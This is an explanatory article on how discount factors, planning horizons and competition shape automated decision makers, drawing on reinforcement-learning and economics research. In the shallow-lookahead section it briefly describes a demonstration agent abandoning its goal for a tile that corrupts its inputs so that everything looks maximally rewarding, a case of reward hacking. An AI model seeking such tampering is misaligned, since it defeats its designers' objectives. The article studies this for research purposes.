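# How competition shortens the planning horizons of automated decision makers

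## What a discount factor and a planning horizon are

A planning horizon is how far into the future a decision maker looks when it chooses what to do now. Trading programs, pricing software and agents that run on language models all have one, even if no engineer wrote it down. Competition can shorten it, because a rival may take a gain before the agent collects it, or an owner may scrap a program whose early results lag behind another's. Competition can also reward patience, for instance between firms that deal with each other for years. Telling these cases apart requires a precise definition of a horizon, and the most useful vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

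### Rewards and their weights

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that makes decisions, and its *environment* is whatever those decisions affect. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, describes the two as players taking turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well things just went. Some interactions go on indefinitely. Others have a built-in end, such as checkmate or the closing bell of a stock exchange, and one run from start to end is called an *episode*.

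The agent should collect as much reward as it can over its whole run, not just at the next step. But if the run never ends, the sum of rewards usually grows without limit, and the long-run average has a different defect, which Hutter (2006) illustrates with a small game in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. The agent may claim a reward once, at any step k, and receives (k−1)/k. The reward is always slightly larger one step later, so an agent that maximises over an infinite life never claims it and ends up with nothing.

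Discounting is the standard remedy. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay, and the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Economists write the discount factor γ as β or δ. In Hutter's game, an agent with γ = 0.99 collects its reward at about the tenth step, because after that, another step of waiting loses more through discounting than it adds to the reward. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is fully *myopic*. The term describes only how the agent weights rewards over time, not its speed or intelligence.

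The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This total is the usual measure of the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the total weight | Steps holding 95% of it | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

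When the discount factor is close to 1, small differences in it change the planning horizon a great deal. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, with a little over a third of the total weight.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a definition of the horizon that works for any weights with a finite sum. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, an agent that ignores rewards past this horizon misjudges the value of a plan by at most ε.

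| Discounting | Weight of step t | ε-effective horizon at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon m | equal up to step m, then zero | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε) |
| Geometric | γᵗ | log ε / log γ |
| Power, with p > 1 | t^(−p) | about (ε^(1/(1−p)) − 1) · t |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about −2√t · log ε + (log ε)² |

Only ordinary geometric discounting gives a horizon that stays constant. With a fixed end, the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. An agent 100 steps from the end has 95% of its remaining weight within the next 95 steps. Under power discounting, the horizon grows with the agent's age. For p = 2, half of the remaining weight lies within a span equal to that age. Hutter finds this similar to human planning, since people aged k years seldom plan much more than k years ahead.

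*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard a task is to learn, which is unrelated to how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. It is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it scores the resulting positions by random play.

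### Hazard has the same effect as discounting

An agent can behave as if it discounts heavily when it hardly discounts at all. Suppose that at every step there is a chance h, the *hazard rate*, that a future reward disappears before the agent can collect it. A reward t steps away survives with probability (1−h)ᵗ. An agent that cares about the average outcome then values it at

γᵗ(1−h)ᵗ r = [γ(1−h)]ᵗ r,

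exactly the value that an agent with the lower factor γ(1−h) would give it in a world without hazard. With γ = 0.999 and a hazard of 1% per step, the product is 0.989, and the effective horizon drops from 1,000 steps to 91. Making the agent more patient barely helps, because even γ = 1 yields only 1/h = 100 steps. Once h is well above 1−γ, the environment sets the horizon and the designer's choice of γ hardly matters.

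*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole discount as a survival probability. If events that end the episode occur at a known constant rate λ in continuous time, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ when γ = e^(−λ). On this reading, γ is the probability that the episode continues for one more step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends the equivalence to episodes whose random lengths follow other distributions. The right weight for step t is then the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. Lenders similarly charge more interest to borrowers who are more likely to default, an example from *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*.

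Rivals can be a source of the hazard h. In that case, γ(1−h) is an *as-if discount factor*, the factor with which a sole decision maker would behave as this agent does among rivals. This equivalence assumes that the agent's own actions don't change h. An agent that can drive off or provoke a rival faces a different problem, which a single discount factor may not capture.

It also assumes that the agent knows the hazard rate. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Sozou worked out what follows if it does not. Fedus and colleagues take over his derivation. Spread belief about λ over an exponential distribution with mean k, average the survival curves e^(−λt) over that distribution, and the result is

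∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which experimenters have repeatedly found in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because every step survived is evidence that the hazard is low. With an average hazard of 0.1 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps 9% of its value if the agent is unsure of the rate, but about 0.005% if it knows the rate is exactly 0.1. The hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so Leike's ε-effective horizon does not exist for them.

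Hyperbolic weights, unlike geometric ones, can also reverse a preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now. If both dates were a year later, many of the same people would wait the extra day, reasoning that a promise still good on day 365 will probably be good on day 366.

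### Four things that "short horizon" can mean

People use "planning horizon" for at least four different conditions, which one example can illustrate. A trading agent holds shares that it can sell today for $100 each. A buyer has announced that it will pay $110 per share in sixty days, and holding a share costs a cent a day.

An agent that puts **low weight on later rewards** foresees the $110 payment in 60 days but multiplies its value by 0.99 for each day of delay. Since 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55, the agent values the payment at about $60 and sells today.

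**Shallow lookahead.** Suppose the agent gives every future dollar full weight but searches only ten days ahead. The payment lies beyond the search, so the agent counts only the cost of holding and sells today. Aslanides's software has separate settings for the discount function and the search depth. In one of his demonstrations, an agent with a six-step search explored a maze for a reward dispenser until it came within six steps of a tile that would corrupt its inputs and make everything look maximally rewarding. It then abandoned the dispenser and went straight to the tile. It changed course because the tile had come within range of its search, not because the weights it gave future rewards had changed. Shallow lookahead can also make an agent wait too long. In Hutter's cashing-in game, an agent that compares only cashing in now with cashing in at the next step always finds waiting better,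 so it never cashes in.

An agent can act fast and have a horizon of any length. The agent here holds its shares for sixty days and then sends its order within fifty microseconds of the buyer's window opening. However, γ applies per step, not per second. An agent that acts every millisecond with γ = 0.999 has an effective horizon of one second. To span a trading day of six and a half hours, it would need a γ of about 0.99999996. Engineers who speed up an agent without changing γ therefore shorten its horizon in clock time, perhaps without noticing.

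**Early action forced by circumstances.** This time the agent is fully patient and looks ahead over all sixty days, but each day brings a 2% chance that the buyer withdraws and the shares fall to $90. The offer has a 30% chance of lasting all sixty days. Holding is worth about $96 on average, so the agent sells today, as any competent long-term planner would. Economists call an early move *preemption* when the danger is that a rival will act first.

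### What behaviour reveals about the cause

An onlooker who sees only the sale cannot tell low weights from a shallow search or from an offer that might vanish. Economists have proved a strong version of this for dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person or firm repeatedly picks from a short list of options while looking ahead. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates the result, which goes back to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). For any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices perfectly. An onlooker who is free to guess how much the trader wants cash today can therefore make any β fit the sale. Sozou's theory adds to the difficulty because, as *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, it explains refusals to wait entirely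 by doubt that the reward will arrive, without any impatience.

Changing the situation helps tell these traders apart. If the buyer's payment is guaranteed, the trader who feared a withdrawal will hold, while the traders with low weights or a shallow search still sell. If the payment is brought forward to day ten, the trader with the ten-day search holds, while the one who discounts by 0.99 still sells, since $110 then counts as $99.48. Abbring and Daljord formalise the general idea of looking for variation that changes future payoffs but not current ones. Even this usually narrows β only to a finite set of candidates rather than a single value.

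Most applied studies fix β somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99 instead of estimating it, according to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, although studies that do estimate it often find lower values. Their method adds assumptions about the shape of payoffs, for example that a crop never becomes less attractive as it becomes more profitable. They apply it to Story County, Iowa, allowing for several types of field with different rotation habits. For one type, the partial rotators, where corn follows corn about 40% of the time, the estimated yearly factor is between 0.681 and 0.848, an effective horizon of roughly three to seven years. They also show how to recover a separate factor for each firm in a market, provided that rivals' past moves do not directly affect a firm's current profit and that it does not matter which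 rival takes which action.

The robotics paper *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates agents' discount factors from their movements. The researchers observe noisy positions of several agents crossing paths and search for the goals and discount factors whose equilibrium best reproduces the tracks. Their method cut trajectory error by more than 33% on average compared with a baseline that assumes γ = 1 for every agent, so differences in foresight do show up in behaviour. But in their simplest test, in which two simulated delivery robots cross an intersection diagonally, many pairs of discount factors fitted about equally well, as long as the two factors were similar and both above roughly 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the symmetry of the game. To choose among the pairs, they added a mild prior belief that agents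 are far-sighted, and they note that one could just as easily add the opposite belief. Their model also has only one parameter for each agent's foresight, so a driver who looks only a few metres ahead would probably be assigned a low γ too, however much that driver cares about later outcomes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that two different reward functions can produce identical behaviour under one pattern of discounting and different behaviour under another. An observer who infers a reward function that perfectly fits an agent's past behaviour may therefore still mispredict what the agent will do when its horizon lengthens or shrinks.

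An engineer can often read a program's γ and search depth from its settings, which isn't possible with a human decision maker such as a farmer. These settings show how the program weighs the future and how far ahead it looks, but not whether it would have gained anything by waiting, which depends on who else is in the market. The question is therefore which of four things competition changes, and when: the weight an agent puts on later rewards, how far ahead it searches, how fast it acts, or only what waiting is worth.

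## How designers choose an agent's discount factor

The discount factor in an agent's settings need not match how much its designer cares about the future. The *evaluation discount factor* expresses what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The *training discount factor* is the one the agent uses while it learns or plans, and it is often lower. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues note in *POMRL* (2022) that researchers usually score Atari-playing programs on undiscounted points, an evaluation factor of 1, but train them with a smaller factor.

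One reason for the gap is that looking further ahead takes more computing. But a lower training factor can help even when computing is unlimited. An agent usually plans with a model of the world estimated from limited data, and the model's errors accumulate over a long plan. Planning only a short way ahead may therefore earn more reward in the long run.

### The planning-loss bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made this precise for Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of an agent's problem. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent knows the rewards but must estimate the probabilities from n observed outcomes of each action in each state. It then computes the *policy*,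 a rule that assigns an action to every state, that would be optimal if its estimates were exact and the discount factor were γ.

The *planning loss* is how much less this policy earns than the best possible one, when both run in the real environment and the designer judges them by γ_eval. Jiang and colleagues take the state where the gap is largest. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is no more than

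R · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2SA·N(γ)/p) / 2n ),

where R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N(γ) is a count of policies explained below.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the far future. It equals R times the gap between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), and is zero when the training factor equals the evaluation factor. The second term is the loss from planning with a faulty model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the training horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

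N(γ) is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, given the known rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, and it takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set, because a policy that is optimal at one γ is also optimal at any higher γ in a copy of the environment where each action sometimes leaves the state unchanged. With S states and A actions, the count reaches at least A^(S−2) as γ approaches 1, a sizeable share of all A^S policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a very flexible model fits the noise in its training data. A planner with many candidate policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

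The table below gives the bound for R = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, with the logarithm set to 10, which is about right for ten states and two actions.

| Training factor γ | Loss from ignoring the far future | Loss from model errors, n = 10,000 | Total | Loss from model errors, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.5 | 94.5 | 0.4 | 90.4 |
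| 0.95 | 80 | 17.9 | 97.9 | 1.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 447 | 447 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

Of the four discount factors, 0.9 gives the lowest total when there are 10,000 observations for each action in each state. With a million, the designer should train with the full 0.99. If the logarithm stays fixed, the best horizon grows in proportion to √n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data.

The bound is a weak guarantee because it only limits the loss to below 94.5 in this example, where no policy can lose more than 100. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that in small random problems the full horizon minimises the bound once there are more than about 900,000 samples, far more than such problems need in practice. The bound shows the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its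 size.

### How the best factor rises with data

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The evaluation factor was always 0.99. For each problem, they simulated an agent with data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, and they generated 1,000 separate datasets for each number of runs. The agent built its model from each dataset and planned with each of eleven training factors from 0 to 0.99.

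For a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased, with its minimum well below 0.99. More data moved the minimum to a higher γ, both on average and in almost all of the individual problems. Even with 50 runs, though, the average best factor stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps for a designer who cared about the next hundred. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same pattern.

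These random problems probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade and ignoring the far future does little harm. The same discount factor could be disastrous in a task where one early mistake ruins everything that follows.

The pattern also appears when the model is accurate but the planner lacks the time to make full use of it. Jiang and colleagues tested a tree-search planner, which simulates possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. They let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision and varied how many steps ahead each simulation ran. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

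Calculating the best discount factor requires the true environment, which the designer doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The designer plans on part of the data with several values of γ, then scores each plan, using γ_eval, in a model built from the rest. In their random problems, this came close to the best fixed factor at every data size. The method is biased, however, because a model built from few observations contains too little randomness, and a myopic policy can look better in it than it is.

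The discount factor can also vary. Khetarpal and colleagues extended the bound to an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it learns about their common structure. It starts each new task with a better model than it had at the start of the last one, so the designer can gradually raise the factor. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that sets its horizon separately in each state, looking further ahead where its model has proved accurate.

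### Discounting as regularisation

Many agents learn without building an explicit model. They learn a *value estimate* for each state, which predicts the total discounted reward from that state onward. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that lowering the discount factor used in training acts as a regularizer for these agents.

In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves from state s to state s′, collects reward r, and adjusts its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). A little algebra turns this error into

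(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ) r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) ] − (1 − γ/γ_eval) · V(s).

The expression in square brackets is the error that an agent with the full evaluation factor would compute, with rewards scaled up slightly. The remaining term pulls V(s) towards zero at every update. With γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the pull is about 9% of the current estimate, multiplied by the learning rate. Statisticians call this kind of pull *regularisation* and use it to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

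The formula also implies that lowering the discount factor should do little for rarely visited states, whose estimates are the least reliable, because the pull acts only on states that the agent visits. Amit and colleagues tested this on 4×4 grids with a randomly placed goal, averaging over 1,000 random instances. Lower factors helped most when data was scarce and covered the states evenly. They also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short run was a poor sample of the whole grid.

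Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots to move. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, repeated each setting 20 times, and scored the robots on undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 did best. With less experience, lower factors generally did better, and for a four-legged "ant" a factor as low as 0.8 did well. Results varied a lot between robots, so they advise designers to test several factors on their own task.

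A designer with a poor model has a reason to keep an agent's plans simple to avoid overfitting, but can often do so without shortening its horizon. On the grids, a standard penalty on large parameters worked about as well as a short horizon, with γ left at 0.99. Arumugam and colleagues closely matched the discounting results by making the agent plan as if some of its future actions would be random, which stops it from relying on a long, precise sequence of actions.

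### When the agent cannot observe everything

More data won't always bring the best discount factor back up. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies agents that see only part of their situation, like a robot with a noisy sensor. It uses the *Blackwell discount factor*, a threshold above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the optimal policy. Training above this threshold doesn't help even when the agent's model is perfect, and it adds error when the model is imperfect.

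The threshold depends on how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. If they have no effect, γ = 0 is already optimal. A shop that recommends products, for example, can ignore the future if today's recommendations don't change which ones will work tomorrow.

Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then grouped the states so that the agent could not tell apart those in the same group. This left it with ten, eight, six, four, two or one possible observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as the observations became coarser. With only one observation, the agent has to take the same action everywhere, and γ = 0 was enough. The researchers calculated the policies from the exact probabilities, so sample size does not explain the effect. However, their agents acted only on the latest observation, and an agent with a memory could recover some of the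 information lost by grouping states.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. They trained ten agents for each combination and tested each agent on 100 games. Without noise, agents with a factor of 0.98 earned the most. With moderate noise, agents with some lower factors did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any factor. These results show that noise can make a lower factor better, but a single simple task can't show how often this happens.

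### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) found a parallel result for people. They model a decision maker who values the future as much as the present but can't foresee it clearly. When the decision maker mentally simulates a future event with true value u, the result is u plus random noise, whose variance σ_ε²·t grows with the delay t. The decision maker also knows from experience that the values of such events have mean μ and variance σ_u².

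The best estimate combines the two. On average it equals

μ + D(t) · (u − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ is zero, the estimate is D(t)·u, and the decision maker behaves as if it discounts hyperbolically. With α = 0.1, an event ten periods away gets half its true weight. The curve has the same shape as the one Sozou derived from an unknown hazard rate, but here the reward is certain to arrive and only its size is unclear.

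The two explanations lead to different predictions. Someone with noisy foresight should become more patient with experience, training or time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging-like task with the same timing. The noise also pulls estimates towards μ rather than towards zero. If outcomes of some kind are usually good, this person will overrate a distant bad one, which ordinary discounting would not cause.

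Gabaix and Laibson's decision maker knows how noisy each forecast is and shrinks it accordingly, whereas the planner in Jiang and colleagues' experiments treats its estimated model as exact, so the designer has to lower γ to compensate. An agent that tracked its own uncertainty well would have less need for a low training factor, although it might still behave as if it had one.

### What unpredictable rivals would change

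In Jiang and colleagues' bound, n counts observations of an environment that stays the same. If the environment includes rivals who change their behaviour from time to time, observations from before a change no longer apply, so the useful n can't exceed what the agent collects between changes. An agent that collects 10,000 observations between changes stays in the 10,000 column of the table above, where a discount factor of 0.9 beats 0.99, even if it runs long enough to gather a million. Gabaix and Laibson's formula also implies a shorter horizon, because rivals who make forecasts noisier raise α.

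Unpredictable rivals should lower the best discount factor for training, though this is an inference from results about single agents, not an experimental finding. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that each agent's problem keeps shifting while the other agents learn. This supports the premise that rivals are unpredictable, but it doesn't establish whether the best factor falls, or by how much.

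The inference has weak points. If rivals follow a pattern, the designer can include it in the model, and their changes are then no longer surprises. The designer can also reduce overfitting with parameter penalties or randomised plans instead of a shorter horizon. Finally, α is a ratio that includes σ_u², which also rises if rivals make some positions turn out far better than others. Careful forecasting may then be more useful than before.

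### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. OpenAI trained it entirely through self-play, with 80% of games against its current self and 20% against past versions, so its opponents kept changing (OpenAI, 2018). During one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as lengthening the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes.

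OpenAI's Dota 2 agent acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. A reward's weight halves after ln 0.5 / ln γ steps. Raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 lengthens this half-life from 346 steps (46 seconds) to 2,310 steps (5.1 minutes), and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest half-lives in three well-known earlier papers were 0.5, 4.4 and 46 seconds.

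Starting with a low discount factor and raising it during training fits the theory, because value estimates are least accurate early on. Amit and colleagues count such schedules as a form of discount regularisation.

In a later experiment, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the OpenAI team continued training a skilled agent with various horizons. The agent had originally been trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest tested (six to twelve minutes), though the gains tapered off. The team started from a skilled agent because it did not expect a beginner to plan that far ahead.

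The more patient OpenAI Five agents won even though their opponents were adaptive and the contest was purely competitive. This counts against the simple inference that adaptive rivals favor shorter planning horizons. But OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day, so it could relearn its opponents' habits almost as fast as they changed. The inference is about agents that get few observations between changes, such as a trading program that faces a new competitor and can't replay the market to gather more.

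An average match lasted 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps, so even with a discount factor of 0.9997, a reward for winning at the end would have had a weight of only 0.0025 at the first step. OpenAI therefore added intermediate rewards for things that human players track, such as wealth, kills and deaths. In a simpler one-on-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving at a lower level of skill.

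OpenAI concluded that researchers had underrated existing algorithms, which could handle long horizons at sufficient scale. Park and colleagues had less encouraging results with a different kind of training in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), where agents learned from fixed collections of recorded experience up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many standard methods levelled off far below the best possible performance, mainly because the tasks were long, according to the researchers. Each value estimate builds on the estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate over a long chain. Performance improved when they shortened the chain, for example by updating values across many steps at once or by having one policy set subgoals for another. These methods don't require the agent to discount later rewards more heavily.

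Leaving the factor at a default value can also hurt performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) covers agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. With the common default of γ = 0.99, the agents did well on small problems but failed badly on larger ones, where episodes last much longer than the effective horizon of 100 steps. The researchers suspected that the short horizon was the cause and then tested higher factors.

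### Language models and the end of the episode

Developers of language models often avoid discounting by setting γ = 1, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human ratings. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token counts as a step and γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer gets only about 0.00004 of the credit for a reward at the end. The basic form of GRPO, a popular training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the whole answer scored against other answers to the same question.

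An agent trained with γ = 1 still has a horizon, set by when the episode ends and when rewards arrive. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tasks that end when the program passes its tests. Whether anyone can maintain the program a year later has no effect on the reward, so the agent isn't trained to write maintainable code. Changing γ wouldn't help, so the developer would have to lengthen the episode or pay a reviewer to judge at the end how maintainable the code looks.

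Adalat and colleagues work out exactly when the discount factor γ matters in tasks with a single reward at the end. If every episode lasts H steps, discounting multiplies the reward for every success by the same γ^H, so the best policy stays the same. If an episode can end early, at step T, a success counts as γ^T and the agent gains by finishing sooner. Suppose γ = 0.99 and there are two policies. One succeeds 60% of the time, always at step 20, and scores 0.49. The other succeeds 90% of the time, always at step 100, and scores 0.33. Training would favour the faster but less reliable policy.

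Their remedy is a simple rule. To keep the discounted score within ξ of the true success probability for every policy, choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

For episodes of up to 1,000 steps and an error of at most 0.05, γ must be at least 0.99995. This gives an effective horizon of almost 20,000 steps, about twenty times the longest episode. Setting γ = 1 removes the error, and the total reward stays finite because the episodes are finite. The rule addresses only the bias from discounting, not the estimation errors that led Jiang and colleagues to favor lower factors, so a designer with little data may have to accept some haste in exchange for more reliable learning.

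### Learning at several horizons at once

A designer who can't settle on one discount factor may let the agent learn with several. Fedus and colleagues did this with fixed weights on the factors to reproduce hyperbolic discounting. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn the weights as well.

Two simple choices motivate the method. In the first, going left pays 10 at once, while going right pays 200 after four further steps, worth 200γ⁴ now. The agent goes left if γ is below about 0.47 and right if it is above. In the second, left again pays 10, but right pays nothing, then 50, then −50, which is worth 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because the 50 is too far away, and a very far-sighted one goes left because it also counts the loss that follows.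 Only an agent in between goes right, where the rewards add up to zero before discounting, so raising γ part of the way can make an agent's choices worse.

The full method keeps a separate value estimate for each of several discount factors. A small network learns how much weight to give each estimate in each state, using prediction errors on undiscounted reward. Samiei and colleagues tested the method on three grid-world tasks in a row, each lasting 4,000 episodes. The best horizon for agents with a single discount factor had varied by task: 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items, 32 to 512 for reaching a distant goal, and about 128 for a map with a large prize that vanished after a time limit.

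The vanishing prize differs from a random hazard because the agent could learn the deadline. The right response was to head for the distant prize first and pick up the small nearby rewards afterwards, which takes a longer planning horizon.

Across ten runs, the adaptive agent collected between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points in each task, close to the best single factors. On the last task it won the prize in every run, but it often missed some of the small rewards, and in about half of the runs it gave most weight to poorly suited horizons. The method has so far worked only in small worlds where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. The researchers also reset the agent's learning rate and amount of random exploration whenever the task changed, whereas an agent among rivals would have to detect by itself that its old horizon no longer suited the game.

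## Selection during training that favours quick gains

Developers often use an automatic search to choose an agent's settings. They train many copies with different settings, and a program keeps the copies that score best, so the copies compete with each other even if the task involves no rivals. The period over which the program compares them is the *selection window*. A setting that improves a copy's score only after the window closes will tend to disappear.

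### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It tunes *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a neural network learns. One example is the *learning rate*, which determines how far each update moves the network's internal parameters. For reinforcement learning agents, one version of the method works as follows:

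1. Between 10 and 80 agents start training in parallel, each with its own randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. Every one to ten million steps, the program ranks an agent against the others by its average score over its last ten episodes.
3. An agent in the bottom 20% discards its network and its hyperparameters, and copies both from a randomly chosen agent in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training resumes.

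The whole search takes no longer than a single training run, and the settings can change as the run goes on. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with random search, which trains the same number of agents without any copying and keeps the best one at the end. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and similar tasks, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search. On four Atari games, it averaged 181%, compared with 147%.

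Selection can also lengthen a time setting. In one maze, where the agent had to memorise a goal's location, the population gradually moved towards training the agent's memory over longer stretches of experience. Presumably the longer stretches already helped within a single window.

### What a short window misses

Suppose setting A gains 3 points in the first window and nothing afterwards, while setting B gains 1 point in every window. After one window, A leads by 3 to 1, so the agent with setting B copies A, and B disappears from the population. If the program had waited four windows, B would have led by 4 to 3, and after ten windows by 10 to 3. Random changes may bring B back, but it would again have only one window to catch up.

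Learning rates follow a similar pattern. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explained why in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, using a toy problem with noisy measurements. A small example of the same type is a network with two parameters, x and y, whose error is

½x² + 0.005y².

Each update subtracts the learning rate times the slope of the error. The measured slope in x has random noise with variance 1, which keeps x jittering around its best value of zero. The slope in y is gentle and has no noise. At the start, y is 10 and x has the jitter that a learning rate of 0.5 produces.

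| Learning rate | Expected error after 10 steps | Expected error after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 for 150 steps, then 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The small learning rate quickly reduces the jitter in x but hardly moves y, so it does better in a comparison after ten steps but worse in one after 200. The best of the three schedules makes progress on y first and reduces the jitter in x at the end.

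Wu and colleagues studied *meta-optimisation*, in which one learning program tunes another, or even learns the update rule itself. The tuning program typically evaluates a learning rate by simulating a short stretch of training. They found that it chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even when it simulated 100 steps, and named the effect *short-horizon bias*. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) later developed persistent evolution strategies, a method that still updates the tuning program after short stretches but carries information from one stretch to the next. This makes its estimates of effects on the whole run unbiased.

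Population-based training has the same weakness. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) documented it in networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A good hand-tuned schedule kept the learning rate high for 30 passes through the images before first lowering it. The selection window was 2,400 steps, or about two passes, so the benefit of waiting appeared only after about fifteen windows. Population-based training instead lowered the rate almost from the start.

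The researchers ran the search five times, each time with 50 networks. They then trained a new network from scratch on the best schedule from each search, so that the result would depend on the schedule and not on lucky copying during the search. These new networks classified 71.7% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 76.6% with the hand-tuned schedule.

### Two repairs

Dalibard and Jaderberg's fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group competes on current scores, as before. In the other groups, an agent's rank depends on how fast its network improves under different settings. To measure this, a separate worker, the *evaluator*, trains a copy of the network with the best settings from the next group down. A network with a high learning rate may perform only moderately well now but improve rapidly once the rate falls, and this test counts that potential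 towards the agent's rank.

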